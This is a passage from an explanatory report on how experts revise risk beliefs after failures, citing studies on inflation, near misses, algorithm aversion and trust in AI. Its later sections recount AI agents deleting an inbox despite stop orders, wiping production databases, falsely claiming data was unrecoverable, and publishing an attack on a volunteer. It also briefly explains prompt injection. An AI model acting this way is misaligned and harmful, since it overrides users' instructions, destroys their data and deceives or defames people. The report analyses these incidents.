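For 383 inflation forecasts that members made between 1992 and 2004, the best fit was roughly:

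member's forecast = 0.37 × experience-based forecast + 0.63 × staff forecast

If the staff expected inflation of 2% and a member's lifetime experience implied 3%, the member would on average forecast 2.37%, which puts a 37% weight on experience. That weight may partly reflect other reasons why the whole committee disagreed with its staff. When Malmendier and colleagues compared only members at the same meeting, who had the same staff forecast, the weight was 81%, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

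The members almost certainly had information about inflation from before they were born, but their own experience might still have taught them something useful that the staff's methods missed. Christina and David Romer tested a version of this idea in 2008 and found that departing from the staff forecast made the committee's forecasts less accurate. That result counts against the idea, but it covers departures of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the error came from personal experience.

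Another explanation is that people who have lived through high inflation dislike it more, and so vote for higher interest rates without expecting more inflation. That could explain the members' votes, but it doesn't easily explain why they also forecast higher inflation. They might have adjusted their forecasts to send a message, but the Federal Reserve keeps individual forecasts private for ten years, so they had less reason to.

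These effects last far longer than the 21 months of extra cash. Malmendier and colleagues used a rule in which the weight on a past year declines slightly faster than in a straight line and reaches zero at birth, so a member aged 60 would still give some weight to inflation experienced at 30. Henry Wallich, who lived through Germany's hyperinflation as a child, served as a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986 and dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the committee's history. Malmendier and colleagues warn that he is only one person. The study shows that experience can affect experts' stated forecasts, but it doesn't show that a single failure would, because people live through inflation for years.

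### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a success and a near miss, and significantly different ratings after a failure.

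In further experiments, people who learned about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. According to the paper's electronic companion, participants in one of these experiments all read the same data about failures, but only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made people feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability of failure that they calculated. If so, the feeling itself led people to take more risk at the same estimate. Learning could also lead people to take more risk, but by lowering their estimate, since surviving a danger is usually some evidence that it is smaller than feared. The experiment doesn't show how long the sense of safety would last at work.

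Whether a near miss should reassure anyone depends on what happened. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy, and that one day of hard use has these possible results:

| Result | Fragile machine | Sturdy machine |
|---|---|---|
| It fails | 40% | 10% |
| It cracks but keeps working | 30% | 10% |
| It shows no damage | 30% | 80% |

If the machine cracks but keeps working, the likelihood ratio is 30/10, or 3, in favor of fragile, so the probability that it is fragile should rise from 50% to 75%. Someone who treats this near miss as a success and records only that the machine survived would compare the chances of survival, 60% if it is fragile and 90% if it is not, and wrongly lower the probability to 40%. An agent that tries to delete a production database but lacks the permission is like the cracked machine, and a log that records only "no data lost" would omit the attempt,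 which is the most informative part.

The companies just outside a hurricane's path had a near miss too, yet they became more cautious. In an article on PreventionWeb, the near-miss researchers draw a distinction that could reconcile the two results. People see some near misses as disasters avoided and others as disasters that almost happened. The first kind makes the system seem resilient and can lead to riskier behavior, while the second draws attention to its vulnerability. Harm is probably easier to imagine after seeing pictures of wrecked offices a few counties away than after a project that ended well.

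Aviation's official definition of an incident leaves less room for this choice of framing. According to Georgetown University, the International Civil Aviation Organization includes events that "could have affected the safety of operation," even if no one was harmed, so an airline that applies this definition has to count a lucky landing as a safety problem.

### How far expertise protects

Expertise did not stop any of these groups from being swayed by outcomes or personal experience. NASA staff rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, even though they had professional reasons to care about lucky escapes. Central bankers had some of the best economic data in the world but gave substantial weight to inflation they had lived through. But the effects were mostly moderate. Many doctors continued to prescribe warfarin, the change in the delivery room was small, and in the main estimate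 central bankers relied more on their staff than on their own past.

People may overreact less after repeated bad outcomes. Dessaint and Matray found that companies increased their cash after the first and second hurricanes that passed nearby, but hardly at all from the third onward. Managers may have learned to judge the risk correctly, or they may have gone back to ignoring it. Either way, the finding suggests that an expert who has already seen several agents fail will react less to the next failure than someone seeing one for the first time.

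Group decision-making may also help. Large companies reacted less than small ones, and Dessaint and Matray attribute this partly to collective decision-making, which they measured by how often the word "committee" appeared in company filings. Large companies also borrow more easily and depend less on one region, so committees were not the only difference. The central bankers also decided as a committee, yet Malmendier and colleagues estimate that its interest-rate target in the 2000s would often have been 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower without the members' own inflation experiences. Discussion is more likely to correct for one member's unusual experience than for an experience that most of the group shares.

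Most of this evidence is about experts' behavior. Of the five main studies, only the central-bank study found that experience changed experts' stated forecasts. Dillon and Tinsley found that behavior could change while the calculated probability stayed about the same.

These fields also have usable base rates. Dessaint and Matray could call the managers' reaction excessive because records of American hurricanes go back to 1850. Doctors had clinical trials of warfarin, and economists can compare inflation forecasts with actual inflation. Human extinction from AI has no such record, so there is no comparable figure for judging whether an expert whose estimate jumps after a failure has overreacted.

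A large change can also be reasonable when there is no good base rate. In the hurricane calculation, a manager who started at 6% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points should have raised the estimate to 7.5% after one event. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the manager should have doubled it to 12%. Experts may be similarly uncertain about the failure rate of a new kind of agent, so they could double their estimate after one failure without overreacting. The formula doesn't apply directly to extinction, which can't happen repeatedly.

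## How does everyday use of AI change people's trust in it?

People who work with AI see small mistakes almost every day. These mistakes, and the stretches without any, affect how much they trust AI, meaning how willing they are to rely on it for a task. Trust is different from a risk estimate. One developer may distrust an agent but think it is too clumsy to be dangerous, while another may rely on the same agent and fear it because it is so capable. But trust influences how much access people give their agents, and therefore how much damage a failure can do.

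### Losing confidence after a mistake

Algorithm aversion means losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with about 2,400 participants.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used application data to predict how past students had ranked in their class, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Some saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the correct answers, some made 15 forecasts themselves and got feedback, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid a bonus based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

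The model forecast slightly better than the participants, missing by about 23 percentiles on average compared with about 27 for theirs. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

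Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people predicted which American states had the most airline passengers, a task where participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. The pattern also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both kinds of forecast saw the model do better, but they were among the least likely to choose it.

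It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model. Those who had seen no forecasts knew only that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, and an average miss of 23 percentiles is probably worse than most of them expected. But participants who saw the model err misjudged how it compared with the human. They rated the two sets of forecasts about equally, and then mostly bet on the human. Similarly, an engineer may be right to trust an agent less after it breaks something, but wrong to go back to doing the work by hand if that breaks things more often.

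*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, which describes how people react after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, too, people who hadn't seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecasts.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Most users of coding agents can edit the result, so they may react less strongly to errors than people who had to accept all ten of a model's forecasts or none.

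*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people reacted fairly mildly to errors. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions, and planted one, three or five errors among them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

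The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who wanted only to maximize their average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids started lower but fell less, by 6 cents instead of 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill, but it doesn't suggest that a few visible errors made people abandon the tool.

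### Blaming every system for one system's error

People also use one system's failure to judge other systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total for *Algorithmic Transference*. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had been cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

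The difference was about as large among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology. In another study, participants who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalized just as much as those who scored lower.

Participants gave these ratings only after reading the news story, so they might have expected more errors from algorithms all along. To address this, Longoni and colleagues told everyone in a later study that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong, and the gap remained. They attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all alike, because participants rated algorithms as much more alike than people. When the researchers told participants that the algorithms doing this work had little in common, the gap disappeared.

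Longoni and colleagues consider this an overgeneralization, because government agencies buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own. Generalizing is often more reasonable with today's AI agents, because two products with different names may run on the same underlying model. If they do, a failure in one is evidence about the other. An expert who knows which model each product uses can generalize more accurately than someone who thinks of "AI" as one thing.

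Everyone in these studies read about a failure that had happened to someone else. The studies therefore show that reading about a failure can reduce trust in other systems, but they did not test whether experiencing one firsthand would reduce it more.

### Why AI errors mislead people

When a person fails at something easy, we usually conclude that they would also fail at something harder. Suppose a strong math student gets a simple sum wrong 1% of the time and a weak student 20% of the time. A wrong answer then favors the student being weak by a likelihood ratio of 20. On a hard problem, the strong student might fail 60% of the time and the weak one 90%, so a wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

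This reasoning fails if an AI system is not more likely to make mistakes on problems that people find harder. For example, a strong system might fail on 10% of both the easy and the hard problems, and a weak one on 30% of both. The weak system would then be three times as likely to fail on either kind of problem, so an embarrassing mistake on an easy problem would be no stronger evidence of a weak system than a mistake on a hard one.

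In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge AI as if it were a person. They gave ChatGPT 414 school math problems. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem wrong. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though this expectation was about half as strong as when they predicted a human's answers. Seeing ChatGPT fail also lowered their expectations more when the problem was easy for humans.

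The same habit can make people trust AI too much. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned problems to a human or the AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best choice was to use the AI only for the hard ones. After 60 decisions with feedback, many people still assigned everything to the AI, apparently because its success on hard problems convinced them it was also better at easy ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% made this mistake, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an anonymous "black box."

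Dreyfuss and Raux also tested about 900 parents and expectant parents with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All of them saw real answers that had missed the question, but half saw mistakes that a person might plausibly make and half saw stranger ones. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. For example, if someone asked which car seat to buy, a plausible mistake might be to explain where to install one, and a strange mistake might be to say which baby food is best. The strange mistakes reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the plausible ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

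Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences on a larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected 18,972 examples in which people saw a model's answer to one question and then said whether it changed their expectations for another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, it didn't. A program trained on the data predicted that, for random pairs, people had a 46% chance of changing their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For instance, people who saw a model correctly answer a basic question about color were unlikely to change their expectations for a chemistry question, but people who saw it answer the color question incorrectly were more likely to.

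Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched people's expectations best when someone was willing to use a model at 50% confidence. It did worst when the person required 99% confidence, because its good answers encouraged people to trust it on questions it got wrong. However, the models' scores at that level were very close, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392.

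More experience may not correct such impressions quickly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Newer evidence is mixed. Anthis and colleagues varied whether the tool failed on simple diagrams or complex ones. They expected failures on simple diagrams to deter people more, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. People's general expectations of AI did fall slightly more after failures on simple diagrams. Perhaps participants found the pattern strange but learned it well enough to bid sensibly, though errors in real use rarely follow such a clear pattern.

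Recent models still make mistakes that look odd to a person. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) evaluated 18 models and classified about three-quarters of their wrong answers as errors in visual perception. In 40% of the wrong answers, the model was off by one or had a single wrong element. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture may still be very good at writing software, because the two tasks depend on different abilities.

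An expert who watches an agent make a silly mistake might become more worried, because the agent is unreliable, or less worried, because it seems too stupid to be dangerous. The second conclusion wrongly assumes that an agent that fails at easy tasks will also fail at hard ones. An agent that can't follow a simple instruction about an inbox may still be able to find a security flaw in a server.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

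Some effects of AI are much harder to notice than a wrong answer or a deleted file, even for skilled people who use it every day. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, showed this in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

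Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing, they still estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. The developers' forecast was 43 percentage points away from the measured result, and their own experience moved their estimate only 4 points closer.

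One reason may be that developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. In the button-clicking experiments on rare events, people at least saw the outcome of each draw.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), and the result applies to experienced developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more reliable finding than the slowdown itself.

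METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR explained in Becker, Rush and colleagues' *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that this made the results hard to trust, because some developers refused to take part and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said of doing much work without AI, "my head's going to explode." METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem.

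| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither later estimate rules out a small slowdown. But the missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR (2026) thinks the true gain was larger than estimated and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

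The missing tasks also resemble the hot stove effect in reverse, because someone who no longer works without AI never learns how much time it saves.

Other evidence suggests that AI had become a real help with coding by 2026. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI assistants and agents both increased coding productivity. The gain in finished software was smaller, partly because people took longer to review code that agents had helped write. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, though some METR colleagues disagree.

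Developers who said in 2025 that AI made them faster may therefore have been wrong then and right a year later. They felt faster both times, so they couldn't tell from that feeling when the tools had improved.

Knowing about the earlier trial may have made some experts more cautious about their own impressions. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. METR suggests that they had in mind the gap between perceived and measured gains, although they may also do different kinds of work from the other respondents.

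### What people learn when nothing goes wrong

Most sessions with an agent end without a disaster. Users accumulate good results, and many never see the agent's rare failures. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that "average gains can mask rare but severe failures," so a user who correctly believes that an agent usually helps may still badly misjudge its worst case.

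In everyday use, people also see only some kinds of failure. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in an AI's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems in how companies design and release their systems. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to recognize its benefits. Neither study followed people over time, so neither shows that using AI caused these differences.

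Data from Anthropic give a more direct view of how behavior differs with experience. In February 2026, the company published an analysis of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before actions such as running commands, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.)

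Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The experienced users may well be supervising better, because someone who has to approve a hundred harmless commands will probably stop reading them and could miss a harmful one.

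But the figures are also compatible with complacency. Some of the rise in interruptions could come from the change of settings, because users who no longer get permission requests can't stop an agent by refusing one. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to add a detail they forgot. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the figures don't show how closely they were watching.

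Stopping an agent partway also works only for some mistakes. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of a program, the user can halt it and undo the changes, but if it deletes a database that has no backup, the damage may be complete before anyone can react. Interrupting an agent instead of approving its actions beforehand therefore makes more sense when the work can be undone. An average across all sessions can't show whether users make that distinction.

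The experienced group also leaves out anyone who quit after losing data early on, and those who remained may have been more tolerant of risk from the start. Following the same users over time would help address this problem. To distinguish supervision from complacency, researchers could plant occasional harmful actions in a safe copy of the user's project and count how many of these actions the user catches in time. If experienced users caught more of them while approving less, that would support Anthropic's view.

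### Has the industry got used to unsafe habits?

Complacency can also spread through a whole organization. In a 1996 study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalization of deviance. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in shuttle boosters after earlier flights. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers and engineers gradually came to accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed on *Challenger*, and all seven people on board died.

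In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were similarly treating the absence of a major attack as a sign that their systems were secure. They were giving agents access to private data and powerful tools even though nobody could guarantee that a model would follow its instructions. One known weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that the agent reads.

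The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, took up the comparison and warned that the industry was heading for its own *Challenger* disaster. He also runs coding agents without approving each action. Like an executive who fears AI but keeps building it, Willison can think a risk is high and still accept it for the benefits.

For ordinary mistakes, a long safe record is evidence that an AI agent is reliable. If an agent has completed 1,000 independent sessions without a serious accident, its failure rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%, because at that rate it would have only about a 5% chance of such a clean record. A company with records of millions of sessions can rule out much lower rates, provided it would have noticed the failures.

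The same record is much weaker evidence about attacks. An attacker looks for the conditions in which an agent fails and may wait until the agent has access to something valuable. If nobody has seriously tried to attack an agent, its record will be clean whether or not it is secure, so the record should hardly change anyone's estimate of its security.

The *Challenger* comparison also has limits. The engineers had physical evidence of damage, whereas an uneventful session with an agent may contain no warning. Normalization of deviance describes people who see warning signs and explain them away, as when they treat near misses as successes. The term therefore applies better to a company that keeps expanding its agents' access after repeatedly seeing them try to get around restrictions than to a user who has never seen anything go wrong.

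Another reply is that fewer approvals need not reduce safety if the agent can do little harm. Willison recommends running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and websites they can reach. In a sandbox without valuable data, a user can skip every approval at little risk. This holds only while the limits stay in place, and good results give people a reason to loosen them. For example, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, let an agent work on a real inbox after it had done well on a test inbox.

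## What did people change after an agent destroyed their own data?

In February 2026, Yue's agent began deleting email from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Yue directs alignment research at Meta, so her case shows how an AI safety expert responded to a firsthand failure. Three other people described their own experiences with agent failures in enough detail to compare. Jason Lemkin and Jeremy Crane each lost a company database to a coding agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, lost no data, but an agent published an article attacking him.

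None of the four gave a probability of any AI harm when describing what had happened. Their cases can show what they felt, whom or what they blamed and what they did next, but not how much their risk estimates changed.

### Yue's inbox

Yue knew far more about AI failures than most people who lose files to an agent. Before joining Meta in 2025, she led a lab at the AI data company Scale AI that evaluated models and looked for their weaknesses (IQ.wiki, *Summer Yue*). She had also posted about testing the honesty of AI assistants (Fortune, 2026).

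The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat message. Yue asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. According to her posts in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software condenses earlier material because the model's working memory is full. The condensed version left out her instruction.

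The agent then began trashing every email older than February 15 that was not on a list to keep. According to Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Yue sent messages from her phone, including "STOP OPENCLAW", but they had no effect. She ran to her computer and shut the program down.

Axios' *7 danger moments that show AI's darker side* reports that the agent deleted all of her email, but the agent wrote afterwards that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Archived emails still exist and trashed ones are often recoverable, so the permanent loss may have been small.

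When another user asked whether she had been testing the agent or had made a rookie mistake, Yue answered, "Rookie mistake tbh." She said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. Similarly, people in the button-clicking experiments who had not seen a rare loss tended to choose as if it would not happen. But if only a very large inbox triggers compaction, Yue could have run a thousand more sessions with a small one without finding the fault.

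Before the failure, she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, and afterwards she still wasn't sure whether she had missed one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop." Her messages contained other words too, which may be why they didn't work.

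Two months later, Yue was the contact person for Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks from a new model to acceptable levels for release. Whole teams wrote that report, and it deals with much larger harms than a lost inbox. Her role shows that she was still doing safety work at Meta, but not what she had concluded from the failure.

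Her employer, Meta, did not reject this kind of agent either. In September 2026, a Meta executive said that the company's new assistant, Muse, was "heavily inspired" by OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026). That was a product decision, so it isn't evidence of Yue's own opinion.

### Lemkin's database

Lemkin is a technology investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He has written about his agents for more than a year, so his case best shows what happens after the first week.

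In July 2025, Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform, by describing what he wanted in plain English. Until then he had used AI mainly to answer questions for the SaaStr community. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told it eleven times in capital letters not to change anything, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent also falsely told him that he could not recover the data.

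His first reaction was to ask how "anyone on planet earth" could use such a tool for a real product if it ignored orders and deleted databases (Fortune, 2025). Within days he told Fortune that the technology would get there but was "not quite there today." By then Replit had announced that it would separate test databases from live ones, and SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that he was still a customer.

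SaaStr criticized Replit for letting the agent work directly on live data, and the agent for making changes during a freeze and inventing facts. It also asked whether part of the failure was "our fault," because nobody at SaaStr had realized that the test and live versions shared one database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature that Lemkin believed he didn't have.

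At the time, SaaStr advised using such tools for prototypes and unimportant apps, and building critical systems the traditional way until the industry matured. About four months later, Lemkin had more than ten apps in public use, all built with Replit's agent, and called the agent "part of my team" in SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025). He now attributed the July failure to an app that was too complex and an agent that was "too immature."

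By May 2026, SaaStr had three human employees, and its agents handled much of the marketing and sponsor support for a 10,000-person conference.

This is a large change in behavior, towards relying more on agents. It could still be reasonable, because the same accident is much less likely once the agent can no longer reach the live database by default, and Lemkin had months of further use to judge by.

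In its account of an onstage conversation between Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, SaaStr warns against "scar tissue," meaning the reluctance of people who once used a bad chatbot to try a better one. This reluctance is the hot stove effect, but the warning comes from a man who sells agents and a customer who has built his business on them.

Lemkin trusts agents with far more than he did before the July 2025 deletion, but he no longer takes their word for what they have done. Shortly after the deletion, he said that he should have challenged the agent when it told him the data was gone. In spring 2026, according to SaaStr's *Top 10 Takeaways from The Agents #002*, another agent dropped a colleague's session from a prominent place in the conference program and gave a technical connection as the reason. When the colleague asked it to check its records, it replied that it had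 no evidence for that explanation. Lemkin advised checking agents' work every day.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database, along with the backups that PocketOS could see.

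Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that three months of reservations disappeared and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then had the data restored from separate disaster backups within half an hour of speaking to Crane.

In his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors," not just the agent. He complained mainly that Railway's system deleted the data without asking anyone to confirm, and he wanted confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person.

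Cooper described the cause differently, as a "rogue customer AI" that held an access key with full permissions and used an old route into the system. That route lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions, which Railway has since added. Both descriptions can be true. Either a limited key or a delayed deletion would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent tried to do.

Four days after the deletion, Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI," would keep using it every day, and thought people would be stupid not to. He also said that he had believed his company was protected, and that he doubted people "fully understand the risks we're dealing with."

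The two statements are compatible, but Crane's first interview came only four days after the incident. In the study of doctors, prescribing changed most three to nine months after a bleed, so that interview may not be a good guide to what he did later.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers were already receiving many poor contributions written with AI, so they required that a human understand each change. When an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change in February 2026, Shambaugh rejected it under this rule. The agent then replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

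The agent's entry combined details of Shambaugh's past work and personal information from the internet with invented facts to argue that he was acting out of ego and fear of competition. In his first post, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh called this a first-of-its-kind case of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild." He had earlier complained that AI wasted volunteers' time, but now he was warning about blackmail.

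A second failure followed within days, when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh had earlier asked, in a passage quoted by jmason (2026), what another agent would conclude from the first agent's article if it looked him up. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he treated the false quotations as an example of what he had feared. They were only a partial example, because they misreported his post and did not repeat the agent's accusations.

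Shambaugh didn't know at first whether a person had ordered the attack. He argued that it made little difference, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people without being traced. "I was just the first," he wrote. A reader replied that it mattered a great deal, because people who misuse AI can avoid blame by claiming that the software acted alone.

They were talking about different risks. The article is strong evidence that agents make anonymous harassment easy, no matter who decided to attack. Whether it also shows that agents harm people without being instructed to depends almost entirely on who made that decision.

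The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's fourth post, the owner denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, and said they gave the agent very little guidance, with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me." This supports the view that the agent attacked without an order. But the anonymous owner left the agent running for six days after the article appeared, and has an obvious reason to deny responsibility.

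Shambaugh had little to change in his own practice, because he had not been using the agent and the rule on human involvement already existed. He wrote more posts, spoke to reporters and asked people to analyze the agent's activity. He also tried and failed to stop his website from blocking AI programs, perhaps so they could read his side of the story.

### How blame changes the lesson

These people drew different lessons partly because they blamed the losses on different causes. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of agent often overrides explicit instructions. The engineer then loses a database. The middle columns of the table give invented chances of losing a database over a year, and the last column uses Bayes' rule to update the 20%.

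| What the engineer learns about the cause | If agents often override instructions | If they rarely do | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own setup | 4% | 4% | 1 | 20% |
| The agent overrode an instruction | 8% | 1% | 8 | 67% |
| Nothing (either is possible) | 12% | 5% | 2.4 | 38% |

The loss is the same in every row, but the risk estimate depends on what the engineer blames for it. An engineer who blames the setup learns nothing about whether agents override instructions and keeps the same estimate, while one who blames the agent more than triples it. Getting the cause wrong therefore makes the estimate wrong too. For example, someone who accepts the blame out of modesty, without investigating, stays at 20% when 38% would be right.

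Yue's explanation falls between the first two rows. She blamed overconfidence for her decision to give the agent access, but compaction is part of how the software works and could affect other users too. Compaction also explains the first deletions better than it explains why the agent continued after new orders to stop.

A failure that experts blame on themselves can still be evidence of a different risk, that users will oversee agents poorly. If a director of alignment gives an agent too much access after a few good weeks, people with less training will probably do the same. Yue's mistake is weak evidence about whether models have dangerous goals, but it should lower anyone's confidence that expert users will keep agents under control.

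Lemkin attributed the failure to the agent's immaturity, so each new version gives him a reason to think that the old failure no longer counts. That reasoning is sound if the new version fixes the cause. Separating the databases closed the direct route to the deletion but did not address agents inventing explanations, which happened to SaaStr again in 2026.

Crane blamed missing safeguards at his suppliers and proposed better safeguards rather than fewer agents. Shambaugh drew the broadest conclusion of the four. He wrote that untraceable agents threaten the systems of reputation and trust that hiring, journalism and law depend on.

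Four cases are too few to tell whether blaming AI itself leads to greater alarm, because Shambaugh also differed from the others in two other ways. He had never chosen to use the agent, while Yue, Lemkin and Crane had all decided to trust one and got something useful from it, which gave them a reason to prefer a cause that they or a supplier could fix. The harm was also to his reputation, which can't be restored from a backup as a database can.

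The agents' accounts of what went wrong do not help establish who or what was to blame. Crane's agent produced what he called a written confession, which said that it had guessed instead of checking. A user of a FreeBSD forum objected that a program that predicts text cannot confess to anything. Such statements can also be wrong about the facts. Yue's agent told her that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, but she had concluded that compaction removed the instruction. She had just asked about that instruction, so the agent could have produced its answer from her question alone. A log of what the model had in its working memory before each deletion would be much better evidence.

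### Whose stories become public

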